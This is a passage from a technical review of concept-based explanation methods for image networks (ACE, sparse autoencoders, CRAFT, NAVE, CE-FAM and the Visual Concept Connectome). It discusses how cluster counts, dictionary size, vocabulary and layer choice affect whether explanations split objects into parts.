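A list of separate pieces can still be a fair account of what the network uses. Ghorbani and colleagues placed pieces of a class's four most important concepts at random on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still classified more than 80% of these images correctly. Some of the pieces, such as zebra skin, were textures rather than parts.

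### The number of concepts

ACE uses k-means clustering. The analyst sets the number of clusters, and an algorithm looks for the grouping with the smallest total squared distance between each vector and the centre of its cluster. Suppose a layer has two units, and eight positions in a photograph give these invented responses.

| Positions | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Two on the road | 0, 0 | 4, 5 |
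| Two on the wheels | 10, 10 | 0, 1 |
| Two on the doors | 10, 10 | 4, 5 |
| Two on the windows | 10, 10 | 8, 9 |

Unit A separates the car from the road, and unit B separates the parts of the car. The best groupings are as follows.

| Clusters requested | Best grouping | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Road; car | 66 |
| 3 | Road; wheels and one door position; windows and the other door position | 17.8 |
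| 4 | Road; wheels; doors; windows | 2 |

The number of clusters also affects whether an explanation splits an object into parts. From the same activations, the explanation shows one car with two clusters, but wheels, doors and windows with four. With three, it splits the doors between two concepts that have no natural name. The total distance from activations to their cluster centers can't be used to choose the right number, because it keeps falling until every position has its own cluster.

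A common alternative is the silhouette score, which compares each vector's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. Here the score is 0.66 for two clusters and 0.78 for four, so it would favour the division into parts. But the layer also separates the car from the road, and choosing a single number of clusters hides one of these two levels.

The number of clusters varies in practice. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive tool built on ACE. It cuts photographs into the same numbers of segments as ACE but requests 10 clusters per class by default instead of 25. Users can change the number of clusters, the layer and the segment sizes. Because the tool also uses a different network, GoogLeNet, comparing its concepts with ACE's doesn't isolate the effect of using fewer clusters.

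Ghorbani and colleagues tried an algorithm that sets the number of clusters automatically, but it typically gave 30 to 70, which they still had to simplify. Even with 25 clusters, ACE found separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces. The researchers couldn't tell whether the network represents these surfaces differently or whether the three concepts should be one.

### The size of an SAE dictionary

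Researchers choose the number of features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and the full list of features is called its dictionary. In a larger dictionary, several narrower features may replace one broad feature, which is called feature splitting. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives an example from language models. A small SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, while larger SAEs had separate features for its digits and its letters.

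The same could happen to a car. Suppose every patch token on a car is the sum of a "car" vector of length 3 and a vector of length 1 for the part it shows, and these vectors are all at right angles to each other. If wheels, doors and windows are equally common, an SAE could describe these tokens in three ways.

| Features in the dictionary | Active features per token | Share of each token left unexplained |
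|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 7% |
| Car wheel; car door; car window | 1 | 0% |
| Car; wheel; door; window | 2 | 0% |

SAE training favours small errors and few active features, so a large enough SAE learns the three narrow features. The explanation then has no concept for the whole car, although every token contains the "car" direction. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* argues more generally that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, says more cautiously that narrower features may reflect real structure in the network or may just improve the SAE's score on its training objective.

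A dictionary that is too small can instead merge features that tend to occur together, which the review calls hedging. Large dictionaries can merge features too. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a single "red triangle" feature that replaces "red" and "triangle" and reconstructs the activations equally well with fewer active features. Merging should matter most for SAEs trained on one vector per photograph, where a car's wheels, doors and windows usually appear together and a single car feature can replace all three. With patch tokens, merging saves fewer active features because the parts mostly fall in different tokens.

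A broad feature can also remain in the dictionary but fail to activate on some of the cases it should cover, which is known as absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) demonstrates this on artificial data with a known hierarchy, where an ordinary SAE's broad features did not activate whenever their narrower ones did. An absorbed "car" feature could stop activating on the wheels once the dictionary had a "wheel" feature, leaving holes in its concept map.

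### Hierarchical SAEs

Researchers designed Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, to learn broad and narrow features together. One version adds up the reconstruction errors of nested dictionaries:

loss = Σ_m ‖v − v̂_m‖,

where v is the activation vector and v̂_m is its reconstruction from the first m features. The first few features have to reconstruct the vector by themselves, which pushes them to be broad. Later features can fill in the details.

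Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, instead nested the number of active features in powers of two. On CLIP's image vectors, one version with 6,144 features left only 0.7% of the variation unexplained, compared with 17% for an ordinary SAE limited to 64 active features. But 83% of its features were inactive on an average image, which leaves about 1,050 active, so an explanation using all of them would still need heavy pruning. They validated more than 120 named concepts, such as "smile" and "germany". Since they used one vector per image, their features can't show where in an image a part is.

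*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested whether the nested dictionaries match a human hierarchy. The researchers trained an SAE on CLIP's vectors for photographs of plants, animals and other organisms. Its nested dictionaries had 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 features, matching the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the dataset. For each feature, they took the 16 images that activated it most and measured how far down the tree of life the species in them still shared a group. The average depth, from the broadest set of features to the narrowest, was 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06. Depth rose slightly overall but fell at the second set. Because the test compared kinds of organism, it doesn't show that a broad "bird" feature splits into beaks and wings.

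The same researchers varied the settings of SAEs trained on ordinary photographs. They scored each feature by the similarity of the images that activate it, so narrower features score higher. At layer 22 of CLIP, increasing the number of features in an ordinary SAE from the layer's number of dimensions to 64 times that number raised the highest score from 0.66 to 1.00, but the average only from 0.14 to 0.17. The number of active features affected the average more. In a Matryoshka SAE on CLIP's final output, reducing the active features from 50 to one raised the average from 0.07 to 0.37, but lowered the share of variation explained from 75% to 31%.

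In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six types of SAE on CLIP, DINOv2 and the image encoder of Gemma-4. They linked a broad feature to a narrower one if the broad one was usually active whenever the narrower one was. Most types gave hierarchies of only about two levels. Zaigrajew and colleagues' design went deeper on CLIP, with 1,147 of its 3,341 linked features at the third level or below. The trends were similar across the three networks, so Grandien and colleagues attribute the difficulties mainly to SAE training, not to the networks.

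One example hierarchy, built from features that are active together, goes from birds to chickens, and from chickens to roosters, hens and eggs. A hen is a kind of chicken, but an egg is neither a kind of chicken nor a part of one. Such a hierarchy therefore can't be read as a part-whole hierarchy without checking each link.

### The vocabulary

The words available for labelling can change the level of an explanation even if the activations and the concepts stay the same. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) describes a method that lets users supply their own lists of words. A separate model outlines the listed concepts in the photographs. As in Mu and Andreas's work, a search then looks for the formula of up to three concepts that best matches a unit's responses.

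La Rosa and Gilpin applied this to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species. They used three vocabularies to explain one range of a single unit's responses. The explanation built from a list of shapes, colours and species described the whole bird, while the one built from a list of body parts described it in terms of parts. Combining the two lists gave the highest IoU.

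They conclude that the unit recognises certain species and coloured birds as well as specific parts of them. The higher score for the combined vocabulary only weakly supports this. Every formula from the separate lists is still available in the combined one, so adding words could never lower the score if the search always found the best formula.

How users divide words into lists also matters, because the outlining model gives each pixel only its most likely concept within a list. A pixel on the tyre could count as both "car" and "wheel" only if the two words were in separate lists.

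An unsuitable vocabulary can produce strange labels. When La Rosa and Gilpin tested the bird network on ADE20K's photographs and labels, some of the best-matching concepts were "pool table" and "car". A fixed vocabulary from another dataset gave labels like "bird" and "animal", which name whole objects but are too general to explain how the network distinguishes species.

In a study, 100 participants rated the labels from the custom vocabulary as much more relevant to the bird task than those from the fixed one (4.30 against 2.59 on a scale from 1 to 5). They rated the two sets of labels nearly the same on whether they had the right level of detail (3.27 against 3.22).

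Even with the same vocabulary, labels can depend on how the concepts were outlined. For a network trained on scenes, La Rosa and Gilpin compared labels based on human outlines of ADE20K concepts with labels based on the model's outlines of the same concepts. The two agreed on 91% of concepts in one range of weaker responses, but only 56% in the strongest range.

### What a fair comparison of layers needs

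To show that depth itself merges parts into wholes, a comparison has to keep four things the same at every layer:

- The grid, or at least the resolution at which the method compares and displays concepts.
- The input pieces, including the photographs and the size of any segments.
- The number of concepts. For SAEs, this means both the size of the dictionary and the number of active features.
- The vocabulary, including the outlines that define each word.

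Several published comparisons meet most or all of these conditions, but the ones that do don't measure how an explanation divides an object.

| Comparison | Grid | Input pieces | Number of concepts | Vocabulary | Does it show how an object is divided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit labels at conv5_1 and conv5_3 of VGG-16 | Same | Same | 512 units at both | Same | Only indirectly, by counting part and object labels |
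| Neuron labels in 12-layer transformers | Same | Same | 768 neurons per layer | Same | No, it has no category for parts |
| SAEs at layers 11, 17, 22 and 23 of CLIP | Not relevant, one token per image | Same | Same | None | No, it measures the similarity of images |
| Police-van concepts in ResNet-50 | Different | Different numbers of photographs | Five at both | Names chosen by eye | Yes |

Of the comparisons that distinguish parts from objects, the VGG-16 comparison is the best controlled. In that one network, the deeper layer matched many more objects than the shallower one but only slightly fewer parts.

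Comparing two layers can be misleading even if both use the same number of clusters. If one layer distinguishes more kinds of background, more of its clusters will go to streets and sky, leaving fewer for the van. It would be fairer to increase the number of clusters step by step at each layer and record when the van first splits into parts.

ACE would suit such a test because it can run the same segments through any layer. Averaging each segment's activations over all positions would give one vector per segment, so grid size would matter much less. Researchers could then cluster the same van segments at two layers and name the clusters at both using the same set of outlined parts and objects. If the van split into parts only at a higher number of clusters in the deeper layer, and this held for many classes, it would be good evidence that depth merges parts.

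## How can a method choose the layer or show an object together with its parts?

Some methods avoid relying on a single layer by splitting a late concept at an earlier layer, joining several layers, or picking a layer for each concept. They can put "wheel" and "car" in the same explanation, but that doesn't show that the network builds its car concept from wheels. Of the four designs below, only *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) measures such a link. It estimates how much each concept contributes to concepts at deeper layers, though it checks these estimates only indirectly.

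### Splitting a late concept at an earlier layer

When a concept at a late layer is hard to interpret, CRAFT, the method by Fel and colleagues, looks for clearer concepts at an earlier layer, where neural collapse should have merged less:

1. Collect the images that the network classifies as, say, "parachute", including any that it gets wrong. Cut crops from them and enlarge each crop to the size of a full input.
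2. Run the crops through the network up to a late layer and average each activation map over all positions. With n crops and p units, this gives a table A with n rows and p columns.
3. Choose a number of concepts, r, and factorise A into two smaller tables, U and W.
4. If concept j is unclear, take the 10% of crops that express it most strongly, according to column j of U.
5. Run these crops up to an earlier layer and factorise again. The new concepts are the sub-concepts of j.

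The factorisation in step 3 solves

(U, W) = argmin ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Each of the r columns of W is a concept, meaning a pattern of responses across the p units. U has a row for each crop and shows how strongly the crop expresses each concept. Suppose a layer has two units, "canopy" is the pattern (3, 1) and "sky" is (0, 2). A crop with responses (6, 4) is then two parts canopy and one part sky. A crop can express several concepts at once, whereas ACE assigns each segment to a single cluster.

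Fel and colleagues use the parachute class as their example of splitting a concept. Suppose there are 2,000 crops (the numbers here are invented) and a late-layer concept mixes canopies, cords and the people hanging from them. CRAFT would take the 200 crops that express the concept most and factorise their activations at an earlier layer. This might separate the three, or it might instead separate red canopies from blue ones, since nothing in the factorisation favours parts over varieties.

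CRAFT doesn't fully choose the layer either, because someone has to decide which concepts are unclear and which earlier layer to try. It does meet two of the conditions for a fair comparison of layers, since it uses the same crops at both layers and averages over positions.

Fel and colleagues tested the sub-concepts on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other volunteers. In one test, participants saw five crops from the same class and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept. In the other, they saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which group it fitted better.

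| Result | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Found the odd crop among crops of a concept | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Found the odd crop among crops of a sub-concept | 74.8% | 67.0% |
| Preferred the sub-concept for a crop in both groups | 76.1% | 75.0% |

People picked the odd crop more often than the 20% expected from random guessing, so they found both levels fairly coherent. The improvement for sub-concepts was statistically significant only for non-experts (p = 0.043, against 0.18 for experts).

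The clear preference for sub-concepts in the second test is weaker evidence than it seems, because a smaller and more uniform group will probably suit a crop better whichever layer it comes from. To show that the earlier layer matters, the researchers would need to factorise the same 10% of crops again at the late layer and compare the results. The participants also judged only how well the crops went together, not whether a sub-concept showed a part of the larger one.

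CRAFT also estimates how much each concept affects the class score. It multiplies each concept's values in U by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations from the result, and records the score Y that the rest of the network computes. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index,

S_i = E[Var(Y | M_other)] / Var(Y),

where M_other stands for the random multipliers of all the other concepts. The numerator is the average variation that remains when only concept i varies. If Y were 3 times the canopy's multiplier plus 1 times the sky's, the canopy would have an index of 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9.

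When Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of this index, the class score fell faster than when they used TCAV's order, so the index seems to be a good measure of how concepts affect the class. It doesn't measure how a sub-concept affects the late concept it came from, and Kowal and colleagues criticise CRAFT for lacking any such measure.

### Joining several layers before looking for concepts

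*Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) presents NAVE, which combines layers from the start. The user selects the number of clusters and some of the network's blocks. In ResNet-50, the blocks are its four groups of layers.

1. Record the activation maps at the end of each selected block, and enlarge the coarser ones to match the finest grid.
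2. At every position, scale each block's vector to a length of 1, then multiply it by C_min/(1 + C_b). C_b is the number of units in that block and C_min the number in the shallowest selected block.
3. Join the vectors from all the blocks into one long vector per position.
4. Group the positions with k-means clustering.

The resulting map assigns each position to exactly one cluster. A position on a tyre can't belong to both "wheel" and "car", so NAVE uses several depths but doesn't show an object together with its parts. Boubekki and colleagues mention hierarchical clustering as an alternative to k-means. It would produce nested groups, which could include wheels inside a car, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of positions.

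The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on photographs of 200 bird species to find out which blocks carry useful information. They formed 20 clusters for each species, 4,000 in total, and described every photograph by the share of its positions that fell in each cluster. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict the species from these shares alone. They repeated the test on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes.

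| Selected blocks | Birds | STL-10 | STL-10, without the multiplication in step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 61.6% | 88.7% | – |
| Last two | 66.0% | 89.5% | 90.0% |
| Last three | 54.6% | 86.2% | 90.2% |
| None (the network's own answer) | 56.8% | 87.6% | 87.6% |

Adding the second-to-last block helped with the birds, but adding a third block reduced accuracy below the network's own. Boubekki and colleagues suspect that the random forest does worse because the third block's information is less condensed.

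The multiplication in step 2 could also explain the drop. In a standard ResNet-50, the last three blocks have 512, 1,024 and 2,048 units, so step 2 multiplies their vectors by about 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Because k-means uses squared distances, a difference in the shallowest of these blocks counts about 16 times as much as an equal difference in the last one. Without the multiplication, three blocks did slightly better than two on STL-10. The researchers didn't report results without it for the birds, so the 54.6% doesn't show that the third block is unhelpful in itself.

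The test also measures only whether the clusters contain information about the species. Clusters for beaks and wings would help identify the species, but so would clusters for patches of colour.

The number of clusters also matters. In another test, Boubekki and colleagues took the segment whose box best matched an outlined object and counted it as correct if the two boxes had an IoU above 0.5. They compared three networks trained on ImageNet, including a small vision transformer (ViT-S) and the larger ViT-B, on two sets of photographs.

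| Network | Photographs | 3 clusters | 5 clusters | 7 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | VOC07 | 53.2% | 61.2% | 44.1% |
| ResNet-50 | COCO20k | 45.4% | 57.3% | 60.0% |
| ViT-S | VOC07 | 62.0% | 68.7% | 66.0% |
| ViT-S | COCO20k | 53.6% | 64.1% | 66.1% |
| ViT-B | VOC07 | 49.6% | 44.1% | 39.8% |
| ViT-B | COCO20k | 50.0% | 48.6% | 45.5% |

Too few clusters can merge an object with its background, and too many can split it. The best number differs between the two sets for both ResNet-50 and ViT-S, so no fixed number gives whole objects everywhere. All these scores are somewhat inflated, because the method picks the best segment by comparing the candidates with the correct answer.

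Boubekki and colleagues suggest that ViT-B does badly because it divides objects into small, less meaningful components. Its score falls as the number of clusters grows, which fits this idea. However, a ViT-S with random weights has similar scores on VOC07 (52.6%, 45.2% and 41.7%), so ViT-B's clusters may not follow objects at all. Extra clusters also don't always reveal parts. In a portrait of a woman surrounded by flowers, ten clusters separated the upper flowers from the lower ones.

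### Picking a layer for each concept

NAVE uses the same blocks for every concept, but the best layer for "wheel" may not be the best for "car". In *CE-FAM*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) choose the layer separately for each word on a list.

They take a trained classifier, average its activation maps over positions at the end of each group of layers, and join the averages into one vector z, which has 3,840 numbers for ResNet-50. A small extra network, h, learns to turn z into the vector that CLIP gives for the same image. The score for "wheel" is then

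S = h(z) · e,

where e is CLIP's vector for the text "a photo of a wheel". For each group of layers, CE-FAM weights every activation map by how much S responds to changes in it, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. This produces four candidate concept maps, and the method picks one as follows:

1. In each group, rank the units by their importance for S.
2. Replace the value of the most important unit with the average for the group, then do the same for the next one, up to 20 units.
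3. Record how far S has fallen after each replacement, and compute the area under the resulting curve.
4. Use the map from the group with the largest area.

For example, suppose the first three replacements lower the "wheel" score by running totals of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09 in the third group, but only by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 in the fourth. If the score keeps falling faster in the third group, CE-FAM uses that group to show the wheel.

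This comparison may be somewhat biased against the last group, because 20 units are 8% of the first group's 256 units but only 1% of the last group's 2,048. If the last group spreads "car" over hundreds of units, replacing 20 might barely lower the score, even if that group represents cars best.

Kuroki and Yamasaki compared the maps with the outlines in Broden. Their accuracy measure is 0 for a random region and 1 for an ideal one, and they count a map as a hit if it scores above 0.5. They reported results for the layer that CE-FAM picks and for the best of the four layers. Identifying the best layer requires knowing the correct outline.

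| Hit rate in ResNet-50 | Objects | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the four layers | 43.6% | 18.5% |
| Layer that CE-FAM picks | 29.9% | 11.0% |

CE-FAM's choice of layer therefore keeps about 69% of the possible hits for objects and 59% for parts, which makes it a usable guide, though a worse one for parts. Even the best layer gives a good map for fewer than one part in five. One likely reason is that CLIP, according to Kuroki and Yamasaki, tends to follow the prominent features of an image and struggles with finer concepts. With the best layer, replacing CLIP with SigLIP, a newer model of the same kind, raised the average hit rate over objects, parts, colours and materials from 24.7% to 29.5%.

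Parts and objects don't have clearly separate best layers. Colours depended heavily on the early groups of layers, but for the other types of concept the third group was useful alongside the fourth.

CE-FAM can show "wheel" and "car" side by side, each at its own layer. It can also measure how much each concept affects the class score by replacing the same units and recording how far the score falls. The choice of layer is less informative about the classifier, because it depends on which layers the extra network h uses for "wheel", and the classifier may use its information about wheels elsewhere. CE-FAM scores each concept separately, so it doesn't measure whether the car concept depends on the wheel concept.

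### Stability as a reason to prefer a layer

A concept vector is of little use if training it again gives a different one. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, therefore score each concept at each layer by

stability = separability × consistency.

One method trains the concept's activation vector several times from different starting conditions. Separability is how well the resulting classifiers tell the concept from all the other concepts, measured by their average F1 score. This score combines the share of the concept's examples that a classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Consistency is the average cosine similarity between the vectors from different runs.

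Suppose the classifiers at one layer separate wheels with an F1 score of 0.9, but their vectors have an average similarity of only 0.4. The layer's stability is the product of the two, 0.36. A layer with an F1 score of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9 has a stability of 0.72, so it would be the better choice even though it separates wheels slightly less well.

Mikriukov and colleagues tested six convolutional networks, including some object detectors. They found that aggregating activations to make concept vectors smaller can improve stability. Gradients, which show how a small change in the activations affects the output, were less stable in shallow layers, and they recommend smoothing them there. Methods that use gradients to compare early and late concepts are therefore likely to be least reliable in the early layers.

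Stability measures whether repeated runs produce similar vectors, but those vectors may not represent the intended concept. If every example picture of a wheel also shows a road, each run could produce nearly the same vector for "wheel on a road". Separability would reveal this only if the other concepts included roads. Separability could also give "wheel" a lower score when it is compared with "car", because most pictures of cars contain wheels.

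### Measuring the link between two concepts

The Visual Concept Connectome is a graph of concepts for one class, with links between layers. Kowal and colleagues build it in three steps:

1. At the deepest selected layer, divide each photograph into segments with similar activations. Then move one selected layer towards the input and divide each segment further. Repeat this down to the shallowest selected layer.
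2. As in ACE, run each enlarged segment through the network, here up to the layer where it was found. Group the averaged activations at each layer into 25 clusters and drop the small ones. The remaining clusters are the concepts.
3. Compute a score for the link from each shallower concept to each deeper one.

To score the link from "wheel" to "car", they first find the concept activation vector v for wheels at the shallow layer, using wheel segments and random images. For each car segment, they then compute D, the distance between its activations at the deep layer and the centre of the car cluster. The question is whether a small shift along v at the shallow layer makes D smaller:

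score(wheel → car) = share of car segments for which −∇D · v > 0,

where ∇D describes how D changes with each activation at the shallow layer. If the shift brings 34 of 40 car segments closer to the centre, the score is 0.85. The researchers repeat the calculation with random images in place of the wheels and drop links that don't pass a significance test.

This formula follows the paper's explanation in words. The paper's printed formula omits the minus sign, so it would count shifts that move a segment away from the car concept. The paper's pseudocode also uses a cutoff of 1 instead of 0. Anyone reusing the score would need to check which version the code uses.

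Like TCAV, the score ignores the size of the effect, so 0.85 doesn't mean that wheels make up 85% of the car concept.

In a VGG-16 graph for the class "tow truck", concepts for wheels and asphalt at one layer both contribute to a concept for a wheel on the road at the next layer. In a GoogLeNet graph for the class "jay", concepts for bird parts, tree branches and background all contribute to the deeper bird concepts. A link between two concepts therefore doesn't mean that one is part of the other.

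### How good is the evidence for these links?

When Kowal and colleagues weakened one randomly chosen concept per layer, accuracy fell faster than when they changed the activations in a random direction. This shows that the concepts matter for the class, but it doesn't test the links between the concepts.

The second check does involve the links. For every concept, the researchers averaged the scores along all the paths from it to the class. They also ran the concept's segments through the network and added up the scores for the class. The two measures were positively correlated in both VGG-16 and a vision transformer, as they should be if the link scores are meaningful. But part of the correlation could come from the segments themselves, because a segment that shows more of the object would probably get a higher class score anyway. The check also tests whole paths to the class, so a particular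 link, such as one from wheels to a car, could be wrong without changing the correlation much.

The graphs also seem to show parts merging into wholes with depth. For ResNet-50, Kowal and colleagues report the following averages.

| End of group | Segment size (share of the image) | Concepts per class | Score of the links to the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 10.4 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 8.0 | 0.55 |
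| 3 | 23.9% | 5.1 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 47.9% | 3.0 | 0.92 |

The networks end with about two concepts per class, typically one for the foreground and one for the background. In graphs that include every layer, the number of concepts peaks at around 20, roughly a third of the way through the network.

Much of this pattern follows from the method. Step 1 creates the shallow segments by cutting up the deeper ones, so shallow segments must be smaller on average. Segments also grow with depth in a vision transformer, from 10.0% to 54.1% of the image, although its attention can cover the whole image from the first layer. The rule for dropping small clusters also changes from layer to layer, which affects the number of concepts. The jump to 0.92 is between two different measures, because the links from the last group to the class use ordinary TCAV scores.

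Differences between networks are more informative, since all the networks go through the same procedure. Kowal and colleagues compared three convolutional networks with two transformers on 50 classes. In the convolutional networks, the average number of links per concept fell with depth. In the transformers, it stayed about the same until the last layer, where the strengths of links to the class also varied more. In late layers, the convolutional networks' concepts tended to cover the entire foreground or background, while one transformer had concepts for both small patches and whole images. Transformers may therefore keep parts separate into deeper layers, though two transformers are a small sample.

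The graphs can help trace mistakes. A ResNet-50 classified a tricycle with a folding hood as a rickshaw. The tricycle's wheel and handlebar segments were closest to concepts from the tricycle graph, but the hood and background matched rickshaw concepts from the second group of layers onwards. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this may have caused the error. They could test this by weakening the hood concept and checking whether the classification changes.

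### From finding wheels to showing that the car concept uses them

CRAFT looks for sub-concepts in the crops that most express a late concept. The sub-concepts describe what these crops have in common at an earlier layer, whether or not the late concept depends on it. Suppose a network computes its late car concept only from bodywork, while its information about wheels reaches the output through other units. CRAFT could still return "wheel" as a sub-concept of "car", because many of these crops show wheels. It could return "road" for the same reason.

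| Method | Link that it measures | Evidence for that link |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | Concept to class | Removing important concepts lowers the class score quickly |
| NAVE | None | – |
| CE-FAM | Concept to class | Example images |
| Visual Concept Connectome | Shallow concept to deeper concept, and concept to class | Correlation between path strength and class score |

A more direct test would remove the wheel direction at the shallow layer and measure how well the deep activations still match the car concept. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* did something similar with features in a transformer, but averaged over all kinds of links. For wheels and cars, the test would need at least two comparisons. In this invented example, the match is 10 before any removal.

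| Removed at the shallow layer | Match with the car concept |
|---|---|
| Random direction of the same size | 9.5 |
| Wheel | 7 |
| Road | 7.5 |

The random direction is a baseline for how much any disturbance of that size lowers the match, so wheels have a real effect here. But the road has nearly as large an effect, and only outlines of parts and objects can show that the wheel, unlike the road, is part of the car.

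Researchers should also repeat the removal on photographs in which something hides the wheels. If the match with the car concept falls just as much there, the direction labelled "wheel" probably carries some other information about cars.
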